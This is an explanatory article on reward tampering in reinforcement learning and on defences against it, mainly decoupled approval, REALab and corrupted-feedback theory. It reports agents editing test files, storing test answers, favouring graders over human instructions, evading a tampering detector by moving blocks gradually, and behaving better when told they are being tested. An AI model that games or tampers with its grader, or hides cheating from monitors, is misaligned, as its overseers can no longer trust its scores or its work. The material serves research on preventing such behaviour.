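# Computing rewards from states an agent's actions cannot have influenced

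## How can an agent change the reward for its own episode?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a score, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that scored well become more likely. Developers now use this method to train large language models to write software, search the web and operate other programs. The training works as intended only if the reward is a fair measure of the agent's work. But an agent that can change its surroundings can sometimes change whatever measures its work, and then a high reward no longer indicates good work. Several designs aim to prevent this by computing the reward from something that the agent's actions cannot have influenced.

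### One coding task

Suppose a developer gives a language model a folder containing a small date-parsing program and asks it to fix a bug with leap years. The folder also contains a file of twenty tests. The model can read and edit files and run commands, and it sees the output of each command before choosing its next step. When it stops, a script runs the twenty tests, and the share that pass becomes the reward. The developer then deletes the folder and sets up a new one for the next task.

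That run, from the fresh folder to the score and the reset, is one *episode*. The *state* is the contents of the folder at a given moment, together with any programs running in it, and each edit or command is an *action*. The agent's *policy* assigns a probability to every action it might take next, given what it has seen so far. Training runs the policy over many episodes and makes the actions that came before high rewards more likely. The script with its twenty tests is the *grader*. A grader is anything that turns finished work into a score, including a person or another model.

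Designers also choose how far ahead training counts rewards. A *myopic* agent is trained to maximise only the reward from its current step or current episode. The date-repairing agent is myopic over the episode, because training never credits its actions in one folder with rewards from later folders. Myopia is appealing for safety because such an agent gains nothing by planting something for a later run to find, or by behaving well now to win more freedom later.

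### Tampering and gaming

The agent can score twenty out of twenty without repairing anything. It can write a program that recognises the dates in the test file and returns the stored answers, or edit the test file so that every test passes. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a set of programming problems that deliberately allows both.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the *observed reward*, which the agent receives, from the *intended reward*, which its work deserves by the designer's standard. Either way, the observed reward here is 1 and the intended reward is about 0.

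Storing the answers is *gaming*. The program meets the criterion as written, and the grader works exactly as its author built it, but twenty known dates are a poor criterion. Editing the test file is *tampering*, because it changes the process that produces the reward. Everitt and colleagues analyze only tampering, which they divide into changing the reward function and changing the information that reaches it.

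An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), gives an example of each. In a boat-racing game, an agent that Amodei and Clark had trained kept circling a small lagoon, hitting the same targets and losing every race. This was gaming, because the score counter worked correctly. In the other example, an imagined house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

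This distinction is not always clear. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes cases of models exploiting bugs in the scoring code. A submission that triggers such a bug may change what the grader does without changing any of its files. Common usage also ignores the distinction. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "reward hacking" for any unintended solution that brings a high reward, and most published counts combine both kinds of case.

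The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Better tests don't help against an agent that can rewrite them, and a grader on a machine the agent can't alter will still give the circling boat full marks.

### Why a short horizon does not help

Myopia removes the incentive to interfere with later episodes. In the coding task, however, the agent can edit the test file before the tests run in the same episode. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.7 on average and editing the test file earns 1. An agent that maximises only this episode's reward gains 0.3 on average by editing the file, so myopia does not remove the incentive to do so.

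An agent can learn to change its own reward without any plan or any understanding of graders. If the policy happens to overwrite a test once in a thousand runs, that run scores 1, and the algorithm makes the actions in it more likely. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this "almost tautologically true". In one study Rogero summarises, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research tested how OpenAI's o3 responds when human instructions and the grading algorithm conflict. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on.

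Agents also cheat when they have no example to copy. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record of teammates' submissions was still empty.

### How often current models do it

Cheating rates vary widely with the model and the task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety firm Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further rates from the same test, with 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok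 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5). These figures are upper limits on tampering with graders in those scenarios, because they also count other kinds of cheating. For example, one agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a file that another team was using. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour, and its rate of shortcuts in one environment fell from 34% to 7%, though the author calls the work tentative. Agents also cheat far more on some kinds of task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports cheating in 37.1% of all passes across 22 models on a set of hacking exercises, though that count includes looking up published solutions, which doesn't interfere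 with the grader.

Asking a model not to hack its reward does not reliably stop it. In the METR tests of 2025, as Rogero reproduces them, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

### A model of corrupted feedback

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning has no room for tampering. It treats the reward as if it came over a private line: whatever the agent does, the score it receives is the true one. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, call this the secure feedback assumption. They replace it with a model in which feedback has to travel through the same world that the agent acts on. (REALab itself is a simulator that stores the reward in the positions of movable blocks.)

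At step $t$ the world is in state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. It also submits a query $K_t$, the item on which it requests feedback. The true feedback is $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$, where $\delta$ is a feedback function of the designer's choosing. What the agent receives is

$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}),$$

where $c$ is the *corruption function*. In ordinary reinforcement learning the query is simply the action taken, and the true feedback is that action's true reward $r(S_t, A_t)$. The observed reward is then $c(S_{t+1}, A_t, r(S_t, A_t))$.

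The feedback the agent receives depends on $S_{t+1}$, the state its action has just produced. Suppose the agent's last command replaces the test file with one that always passes. The command does nothing to fix the handling of leap years, so the true feedback on it is 0. But the dummy test file is already in place when the feedback arrives, and in that state $c$ turns the 0 into a 1. This takes only one step, so even the strictest myopia, which considers one step at a time, would leave the incentive in place.

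The model also distinguishes tampering from plain error. If $c$ always returns $D_{t+1}$ unchanged, feedback is secure. If $c$ makes the same mistakes in every state, some rewards are wrong, but the agent still gains nothing by altering the grader. The agent can gain by producing one state of the grader rather than another only when the mistakes depend on $S_{t+1}$.

An agent can also change its reward by influencing the person who gives it, which is a harder case than files and scripts. Kumar and colleagues' running example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets its user hooked on games, the user's preferences may become easier to predict and satisfy, which would raise its ratings. Here the user's mind is part of $S_{t+1}$, and $c$ is the gap between the preferences the user reports and the idealised ones from before any manipulation. Kumar and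 colleagues expect feedback that the agent can influence to become the norm in important applications, especially where people provide it.

In the standard theory, rewards both define how well a policy performs the task and provide the signal it learns from. These are the same in a simulator with a private reward line. In the coding task, performance depends on whether the program handles leap years, which no edit to the test file can change, but the policy learns from a number produced by a script in the agent's own folder. In a post announcing the work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues write that the objection "but the agent maximized its given reward function", meaning that nothing has gone wrong in such cases, typically assumes the wrong framing.

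### Why learning fails under arbitrary corruption

In general, no learning algorithm can work out the true rewards from corrupted ones. For example, if someone has overwritten the grader with a script that returns 1 for everything, a perfect repair and an empty file get the same score, so the scores don't show which was better.

In a 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues prove a broader result that covers graders whose output still varies. They measure a policy's *regret*, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for that environment. If the true reward function could be any function from states to rewards between 0 and 1, and the corruption function could also be anything, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

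The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which the true reward of state $s$ is $1 - R(s)$ instead of $R(s)$. The mirror's corruption function flips its input back before applying the original corruption, so $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The observed reward in every state is therefore the same in both environments, so an agent sees the same things and acts the same way in both. If it collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror.

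Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could reach in the original, and choose the original so that the gap $M - m$ is as large as possible. The agent's regret there is $M - G$. In the mirror, the best possible total is $t - m$, so the agent's regret is $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$ for any $G$, so at least one of them is at least half of $M - m$, which is the largest regret any policy can have.

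The robot in the shower therefore cannot tell a world where the shower reward is corrupt and baking cakes is the real task from a world where the reverse is true. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, and it is a worst case over every conceivable corruption, most of which no engineer would take seriously. It shows that any method that works must assume something about where the reward can go wrong.

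The assumption that observed rewards are never off by more than a small amount fails in all the examples, because a corrupt state typically pairs a high observed reward with little or no true reward. Everitt and colleagues instead assume that certain states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the lab, and that at most a fixed number of the others are corrupt. They show that an agent that reasons about the likely corruption and tries to correct for it can still suffer nearly the maximum regret, even with further assumptions that make the environment easy. This is a reason to change where the feedback comes from, so that the agent has less to correct for.

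### Two paths from action to reward

To find out what exactly has to change, it helps to draw the causes. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues uses *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose nodes are the agent's decisions, the rewards it maximises and everything else that matters, with arrows from cause to effect. A simplified one for the coding task has two routes:

```
            +--> the work --> intended reward --+
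            |                                   |
 action ----+                                   +--> observed reward
            |                                   |
            +--> state of the grader -----------+
```

In the causal-graph approach, an agent has an incentive to bring something about if it can cause it and doing so raises the observed reward. Something can therefore be worth influencing for its effect on the reward only if it lies on a chain of arrows from a decision to a reward in the graph. The grader's state lies on such a chain. Removing the chain removes the incentive, however capable the agent is, which is the main attraction of this approach over trying to detect tampering after the fact.

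An arrow in the diagram means that one thing may depend on another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. The diagram also has to be accurate, because if the designer leaves out a dependence that exists in the actual machine, the agent can still use it.

The agent's work has to affect its reward, because otherwise the reward would not depend on how well the agent did, and there would be nothing to learn. The agent can also game the reward through its work, so blocking its influence on the grader does not prevent gaming. Designers should still block that influence, and they have found three places to do it.

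One defense is to have the grader score a second action, drawn separately from the same policy, instead of the one the agent takes. If the agent's action damages the grader, that action gains no advantage from the damage. In the notation above, the separate draw makes $K_t$ independent of $A_t$.

Another option is to compute the reward from a state that the agent's action did not affect, instead of from $S_{t+1}$. That state can come from a case in which nobody read the agent's output, or from an estimate of what would have happened if a fixed, safe policy had acted in the agent's place.

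Another option is to have a separate machine, which the agent cannot write to, score a copy of the finished work, perhaps with tests that the agent has never seen. The corruption function then depends on $S_{t+1}$ only through the work itself, which the grader still has to open.

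## How does scoring an action the agent did not take remove the incentive to tamper?

Suppose the agent repairing the date parser runs a command that damages its grader and raises every score. In ordinary training, the learning algorithm credits that command with the inflated score. Now suppose the supervisor instead rates a command that the agent sampled from the same policy but did not run, such as opening the parser's source code. The damage still inflates the rating, but the learning algorithm credits that rating to opening the source code rather than to the command that caused the damage.

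This method, *decoupled approval*, combines two earlier proposals, which were to rate an agent's actions instead of their results and to give the agent feedback on something other than its current action.

### Rating actions instead of results

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Under the rule in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, such an agent picks the action that its human operator would consider best upon reflection. A goal-directed agent, by contrast, picks whatever action it expects to produce the best results. If its user orders it to switch off and it calculates that staying on would serve the user better, it has a reason to stay on. An approval-directed agent switches off if the user would approve of that.

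*Approval* is feedback on how good an action is, considering all its consequences. For example, opening a source code file fixes nothing by itself, so its immediate reward would be 0. Ordinary training teaches an agent to open the file only by crediting that action with the tests that pass later. A supervisor who approves of opening the file has already counted those later benefits. An agent trained on approval can therefore be myopic, meaning that it considers only the feedback for its current action.

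The supervisor doesn't have to know how things will turn out. In an example from Arbital, an agent chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A supervisor who knows only what the agent knows can't be sure which box has the diamond, but can work out which is more likely to have it, and approving of that choice is enough to guide the agent.

Training an agent on approval alone does not remove its incentive to tamper within a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train agents on a supervisor's approval of each action they take, with no credit for later rewards. They use causal influence diagrams to prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But the agent does have an incentive to control the approval for its current action, for example by making a human rater think the action will turn out well. They say their method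 cannot solve single-step reward hacking.

The supervisor could also rate each action before the agent carries it out. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe an agent that sends its supervisor a text description of each proposed action and waits for a score before acting. The action cannot change its own score, even if it wrecks the grader, because the score has already arrived. They call this impractical, since a person would have to respond at every step. Decoupled approval is meant to give similar protection while letting the supervisor rate queries later.

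### Feedback from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues (2017) point out that an ordinary reinforcement learner learns a state's reward only by being in that state. The house robot learns the reward for standing in the shower from a sensor that the shower has short-circuited. They call such a state "self-aggrandising" because the agent never receives evidence against its inflated reward.

In *decoupled reinforcement learning*, an agent in state $s$ receives feedback on a randomly chosen state $s'$, which may differ from $s$. For example, a robot standing in the kitchen could ask a person how good it is to stand in the shower.

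An agent that can get feedback on a state from other states can cross-check that feedback. Suppose at most $q$ states corrupt the feedback the agent receives there. The agent can then learn a state's true reward if it can get feedback on it from a state it knows to be safe, or from more than $2q$ different states. With $q = 2$, five states are enough, because the feedback from at most two of them is wrong and the majority is right. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can get feedback on a state only from that state, and one source is more than $2q$ only when $q = 0$.

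The proof guarantees learning only after a potentially very long time. Its agent moves at random until it has received feedback on every state from every other state, and the bound on how long this takes grows exponentially with the size of the world. With ten states, four actions, and at most five expected steps between any two states, the bound is about 21 billion steps. This upper limit is loose and is meant to show only that learning is possible. But feedback on random states would be wasteful in any case, since most of them have little to do with the agent's task.

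Cross-checking also has a weakness when the agent plans ahead. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) considers agents whose rewards come from a *reward predictor*, a model that learns from feedback what to reward. Such an agent may accept low rewards for a while in order to feed the predictor corrupted data, until the predictor starts to reward the corruption. Everitt and Hutter expect that many practical predictors would be vulnerable to a sustained effort like this. A shorter horizon would reduce the risk, they write, but the agent would lose the ability to plan. Approval avoids part of that loss, because the supervisor does the planning.

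### The policy-gradient algorithm

Uesato and colleagues keep the feedback on the agent's current state, as Christiano did, and decouple only the action. At each step the agent draws two actions from its policy. It carries out one of them and requests feedback on the other, the *query action*. They build this into a *policy gradient* method, which improves a policy by adjusting its parameters $\theta$ in whatever direction raises the expected feedback:

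```
1  set the policy parameters θ to their starting values
2  at every step:
3      observe the current state s
4      draw an action a and a query k, independently, from the policy in s
5      carry out a, which leads to state s′
       receive the observed approval d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k))
6      change θ by α · d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s)
```

Lines 1 to 3 are the same as in any policy gradient method, and only line 4 is different. The action taken, $a$, and the action queried, $k$, are drawn independently from the same distribution, though they can turn out to be the same. If the agent always queried the action it took, so that $k = a$, this would be ordinary policy gradient training on approval.

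In line 5, the supervisor's true approval, $\delta(s, k)$, is for the query in state $s$, before the agent takes action $a$, but the corruption function $c$ acts in $s'$, the state that $a$ produces.

Line 6 updates the policy's parameters. The term $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$, the *score function*, is the direction in which to move them to make $k$ more likely. The algorithm moves them in that direction in proportion to the observed approval and a learning rate $\alpha$. The action $a$ does not appear in this line, so the agent gets no credit or blame for taking it.

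This is also why the method uses approval instead of reward. Later rewards are consequences of $a$, the action the agent took. The query action was never taken, so it has no later rewards and can be scored only by someone's judgement of what it would have led to.

### Why the corruption cancels out

Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption is *additive and query-independent*. In each state $s'$ there is a fixed offset $c_{s'}$, and the agent receives the true feedback plus that offset:

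$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}.$$

In the paper's example, the agent can press a button that increases its feedback score. The increase can be any size, but it doesn't depend on what the agent asked about.

An agent that gets feedback on its own actions has a reason to press the button even if it is myopic. Training drives it towards the action that maximises $\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'} \mid s, a]$, the true approval plus the offset the action is expected to cause. Pressing the button can increase this sum even if the button only works some of the time. If the offset is 10 and pressing the button lowers approval by 1 point, the sum increases when pressing raises the chance of the offset by more than 10 percentage points.

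With a separate query, the average update in line 6 has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde d\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

The first part equals the average update the agent would get if nobody had corrupted anything. We still need to show that the second part is zero.

The offset depends on $s'$, which depends on the action taken. The score function depends on the query. Since the agent draws the two independently, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

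$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

The second factor is always zero. The gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla \pi / \pi$, so averaging over the queries gives

$$\sum_k \pi(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(k \mid s)}{\pi(k \mid s)} = \nabla \sum_k \pi(k \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. If every query gets the same bonus on average, the resulting increases and decreases cancel. When $k = a$, the offset and the score function depend on the same draw, so the average of their product no longer splits into two factors, and the remaining term pushes the policy towards actions that cause high offsets.

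The result holds for an offset of any size and for policies of any form, including neural networks. The supervisor does not have to recognise tampering, because the proof does not require $\delta$ to contain any information about $c$. A penalty for detected tampering, by contrast, fails once the agent finds a method that the detector misses. However, the proof guarantees only that training does not reward tampering for the corruption it causes. The agent will still learn a tampering action if the supervisor thinks it is good work.

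The proof also covers only the average update. Uesato and colleagues further show that, for policies that mix two fixed strategies in adjustable proportions, the average update never lowers the expected approval. They cannot prove that training ends at the best policy for neural networks in general, a limitation shared by ordinary policy gradient methods.

### A worked example

For example, an agent might be able to either do real work or tamper with its feedback. Real work gets a true approval of 1. Tampering gets a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. In ordinary training on approval, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

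With decoupled approval there are four possible cases:

| | Agent asks about work | Agent asks about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent tampers** | 11 | 10 |

In both rows, the feedback on work is 1 point higher than the feedback on tampering. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, the average feedback is $1 + 10p$ for queries about work and $10p$ for queries about tampering, so the gap is 1 for every $p$. An agent that tampers 99% of the time receives very high scores, but its scores for work are still higher on average.

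If a single parameter $z$ controls the policy, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the score function is $1-p$ for tampering and $-p$ for work. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the average change in $z$ is $+9p(1-p)$ in ordinary training and $-p(1-p)$ in decoupled training. At $p = 0.5$, these are $+2.25$ and $-0.25$. On average, the decoupled update makes tampering less likely, and it is exactly what it would be without any tampering.

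Individual updates can still point the wrong way. At $p = 0.5$, a step on which the agent both tampers and asks about tampering moves $z$ by $+5$ before the learning rate, which is twenty times the average change and in the opposite direction. The offset is 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so it adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to feedback in which the true gap between the actions is only 1. To estimate that gap with a standard error of half a point, the learner would need about 200 ratings of each action. Without the noise, one rating of each would be enough, so the protection requires hundreds of extra ratings, all of which may have to come from people.

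If the offset stays the same for a whole episode, the learner can avoid some of this noise by estimating the usual level of feedback and subtracting it, as policy gradient methods commonly do. Subtracting it doesn't help when the offset is present at some steps and absent at others, depending on the agent's own random choices.

### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also adapt *Q-learning*, which stores an estimate $Q(s,k)$ of how good each action is in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Each rating moves the estimate for the queried action partway towards the observed approval. Drawing the queried action independently of the action taken is not enough to remove the incentive to tamper in this method.

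On any single step, the action the agent takes and the action it asks about are drawn independently, but the policy they are drawn from changes during training. While the estimates favour tampering, the agent mostly tampers and mostly asks about tampering, and the same holds for work. Over the whole of training, questions about tampering therefore tend to come when the agent is tampering. Uesato and colleagues identify this as *confounding*, with the policy as the common cause of the action taken and the action asked about.

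To illustrate, suppose the agent with the same two actions tampers 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% of the time in the second:

| | First half | Second half | Average over all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedback on work** | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
| **Feedback on tampering** | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |

Work is rated 1 point higher than tampering in each half. But nine tenths of the questions about tampering come in the first half, when all ratings are high, and nine tenths of the questions about work come in the second, when all ratings are low. A learner that averages each action's ratings across both halves therefore scores tampering far higher than work.

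The algorithm corrects for this with *importance sampling*. It divides the learning rate for each rating by the probability of asking that question at that time, so that a rare question counts for more. In the illustration, both halves then count equally for both actions, and the averages become 6 for work and 5 for tampering. The algorithm always asks some questions at random, even after the agent has almost stopped taking random actions, to keep these probabilities from getting too close to zero. The policy gradient version doesn't need this correction because its score function, $\nabla \pi / \pi$, already divides by the probability of the query.

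Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the difference $Q(s,k) - Q(s,k')$ for any two actions $k$ and $k'$ converges to the true difference in approval, $\delta(s,k) - \delta(s,k')$. The estimates may be too high, but they rank the actions correctly. The proof assumes additive, query-independent corruption and a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so it does not extend to neural networks. They also simulated a small world with the same approvals and offset as the worked example. Q-learning preferred the honest action on more than 80% of steps in 98% of runs with the correction and in 15% of runs without it.

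### When the corruption depends on the question

All these guarantees assume that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every query. The next table changes that assumption but keeps the other numbers from the worked example. Its values are again calculated for illustration, not measured.

| Effect of tampering on feedback | Average for work | Average for tampering | Training favours tampering |
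|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to all feedback | $1 + 10p$ | $10p$ | never |
| Replaces all feedback with 10 | $1 + 9p$ | $10p$ | never |
| Adds 10 only to feedback about tampering | $1$ | $10p$ | when $p > 0.1$ |

The second row is closer to the coding task than the first, because a dummy test file gives every submission the same score rather than adding marks to the true score. The gap between work and tampering is then $1 - p$. Training still favours work, but more weakly the more often the agent tampers, and an agent that tampered every time would get no information about which action was better.

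Damage can also last beyond the step that caused it. A lasting offset has no effect on average, because it applies to all queries alike at every later step. Training must be myopic, because if it credited a step with later feedback, the agent would have a reason to cause lasting offsets. Lasting overwrites do more harm, because they destroy the feedback from the rest of the episode. If the agent tampers with probability 0.1 at each step, and one act of tampering holds all scores fixed until the reset, then by the twentieth step the grader still works in only 12% of episodes. The agent has no incentive to destroy the feedback, but the loss still slows training.

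In the third row, the incentive to tamper returns. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the feedback only on queries about that action. An agent might alter a grader so that it gives top marks for altering the grader, or an assistant might convince its supervisor that convincing supervisors is excellent work. When the agent tampers, its query may also be about tampering, and the bonus counts only if it is. The average feedback is 1 for work and $10p$ for tampering.

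Whether training removes tampering depends on how often the agent tampers at the start. An agent that tampers 5% of the time receives 0.5 on average for tampering and 1 for work, so training makes tampering rarer, which lowers its average reward further. An agent that tampers 20% of the time receives 2 for tampering, so training makes it more common. Decoupling still helps, since ordinary training would favour tampering from any starting point. But the threshold above which training favours tampering is the gap in true approval divided by the bonus, so a bonus of 1,000 would lower it from 10% to 0.1%. A few unlucky updates could also push a policy above the threshold if it starts just below.

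Lasting damage also lowers the threshold. Suppose a single act of tampering adds 10 to all later feedback about tampering in that episode, and the agent cannot tell whether this has happened, so its $p$ stays the same throughout. The relevant probability at each step is then the chance that the agent has tampered at any point so far. With $p = 0.01$, that chance passes 10% at the eleventh step. Even if $p$ is well below the one-step threshold, the cumulative chance would therefore exceed it for the rest of a long episode.

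Uesato and colleagues believe their assumption is "too strong to hold in many real-world settings" because of self-aggrandizing actions. They suspect that decoupled approval would still avoid tampering if the probability of choosing such an action stayed small enough at every step. This fits the calculation above, but they leave the proof to future work. The assumption also fails in REALab, the simulator with movable blocks where they ran their main experiments.

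A query can also corrupt feedback even if nobody carries out the proposed action. The supervisor must look at the action to rate it, and Arbital warns that training on such ratings will favour actions whose description alone distorts a person's judgement. If reading about the tampering action adds 10 to its rating, the feedback is 1 for work and 10 for tampering, however rarely the agent tampers. A separate draw does not prevent this, because the query causes the corruption whatever action the agent takes. According to Arbital, some safety researchers consider this problem a deal-breaker.

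## What did tests of decoupled approval show, and what does it ask of the approver?

The proofs for decoupled approval assume that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action, and they don't guarantee that a neural network will learn the best policy. To test neural networks in a less idealized setting, Uesato and colleagues trained agents in a simulated world where tampering was easy. Agents trained with decoupled approval did almost as well as an agent whose reward could not be tampered with. But the approver was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and a designer facing a new task has no such approver.

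### Feedback held in movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent walks around, collects apples and pushes objects. Most simulators pass the reward straight to the learning algorithm, but REALab represents each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks in the world. The learning algorithm reads the feedback from that distance, so an agent can change its own feedback by pushing one of these blocks.

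At every step, the simulator puts the *offset block* at the right distance from the *base block*'s original position. Moving the offset block therefore corrupts only the next reading. The simulator never puts the base block back, so moving it shifts every later reading in the episode. If the true feedback is 1 and the agent has pushed the base block 10 units further away, the learning algorithm reads 11.

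In the *Unlock Door* task, a large room contains small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. An agent can do all this without going near the blocks.

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback read ever differed from the feedback written by more than 10. This count includes both accidents and deliberate pushes. For comparison, they trained an agent that received its rewards through a private channel and so gained nothing by moving the blocks. It still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, which gives a rough accident rate.

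### Results on Unlock Door

The return in this table is the average true reward per episode.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, with correction | 12% | 11.9 |
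| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with standard training and the agent with secure reward pursued the same rewards, but only the first agent's rewards passed through the blocks. That agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. The chance to tamper eliminated nearly all of its performance.

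Approval without decoupling removed most of the tampering. These agents collected apples until their route took them past a block, moved it, and went back to collecting. They didn't seek the blocks out, because training that optimizes one step at a time gives no credit for walking towards a later chance to tamper. However, switching from reward to approval both limits the agent to optimizing single steps and gives it feedback from a network that can already play. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

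The effect of decoupling is easier to isolate, because the approval agents and the decoupled ones differ only in which action the approver rates. With policy gradients, decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6%, the same as the accident rate. The return barely changed, since an agent that tampers only in passing still collects its apples. With Q-learning, decoupling alone cut tampering from 26% to 19%, and the importance-sampling correction brought it down to 12%, still twice the accident rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest that neural networks may make the correction less effective.

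Each figure is an average over two training runs with different random seeds, or three for standard training. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except under standard training, where they varied by 20. Two runs is a small sample, but the fall from 18% to 6% is four times the largest variation between runs of any approval agent.

### How far the results extend

Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions, in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of what its approver could earn. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded in every world, compared with 35% for approval without decoupling.

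In a second REALab task, *Seek-Avoid*, the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The approver had learned to avoid tampering from a penalty based on the true feedback. Decoupling made no visible difference, as all the approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes. When Uesato and colleagues instead used an approver that ignored tampering, it often disturbed the blocks, and so did agents trained on its ratings.

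The blocks also limit what REALab can test. They can add a constant to all later feedback, but they can't permanently raise the feedback on only one kind of action, which is the corruption that restores the incentive to tamper. The tasks also don't require the agent to handle the blocks, whereas a personal assistant can't do its job without dealing with the person who rates it. Agents never discovered tampering when the blocks were too far from the apples, so Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance, and the rates in the table depend partly on that choice. They treat REALab as a minimum test, so failing it is a strong warning, but passing it doesn't show that a method is safe elsewhere.

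### A detector that the agent learned to evade

A designer could instead keep the ordinary reward and penalise tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering from labelled examples. They subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that estimate passed 50%. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it had not been trained on. It also never stopped the secure-reward agent by mistake, and adding the penalty to that agent's training cut its accidents from 6% to 2%.

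But the agent trained on tamperable reward with this penalty still tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without setting off the detector. Standard agents moved one block to where they wanted it, while this agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It learned this later in training than standard agents learned to tamper, so the detector might have looked successful in a shorter experiment.

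*Steering RL Training* describes a similar test with Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. The model wrote solutions to programming problems and could also replace the function that checked them. With no countermeasure, it discovered this within about 80 to 100 training steps and eventually cheated on 79% of the evaluation problems. Penalizing detected cheating mostly worked, even when the detectors were imperfect. One detector, which read the model's internal activations, classified only 80% of samples correctly during training but kept cheating at 0%. With another, which the experimenters had deliberately degraded to 90% accuracy, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs.

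In the runs where the model began cheating, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of these runs, the model's answers also grew unusually long, and that run's detector was worse at judging long answers. There were too few runs to establish that the model was learning to evade detection. The runs also lasted only 200 steps, so it is unclear whether the detectors that worked would fail under longer training.

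Uesato and colleagues recommend combining such a penalty with decoupled approval, so that the penalty deters tampering that the detector catches and decoupled approval keeps the agent from gaining anything from tampering that the detector misses.

### What the approver has to know

In Unlock Door, the approver was a copy of the network from the secure-reward agent. It estimated the total reward that would follow each action in a given state, and the approval for an action was its estimate minus the average estimate for all available actions. Uesato and colleagues used this approver as a stand-in for a person with good judgement and left open how to obtain accurate approval in practice.

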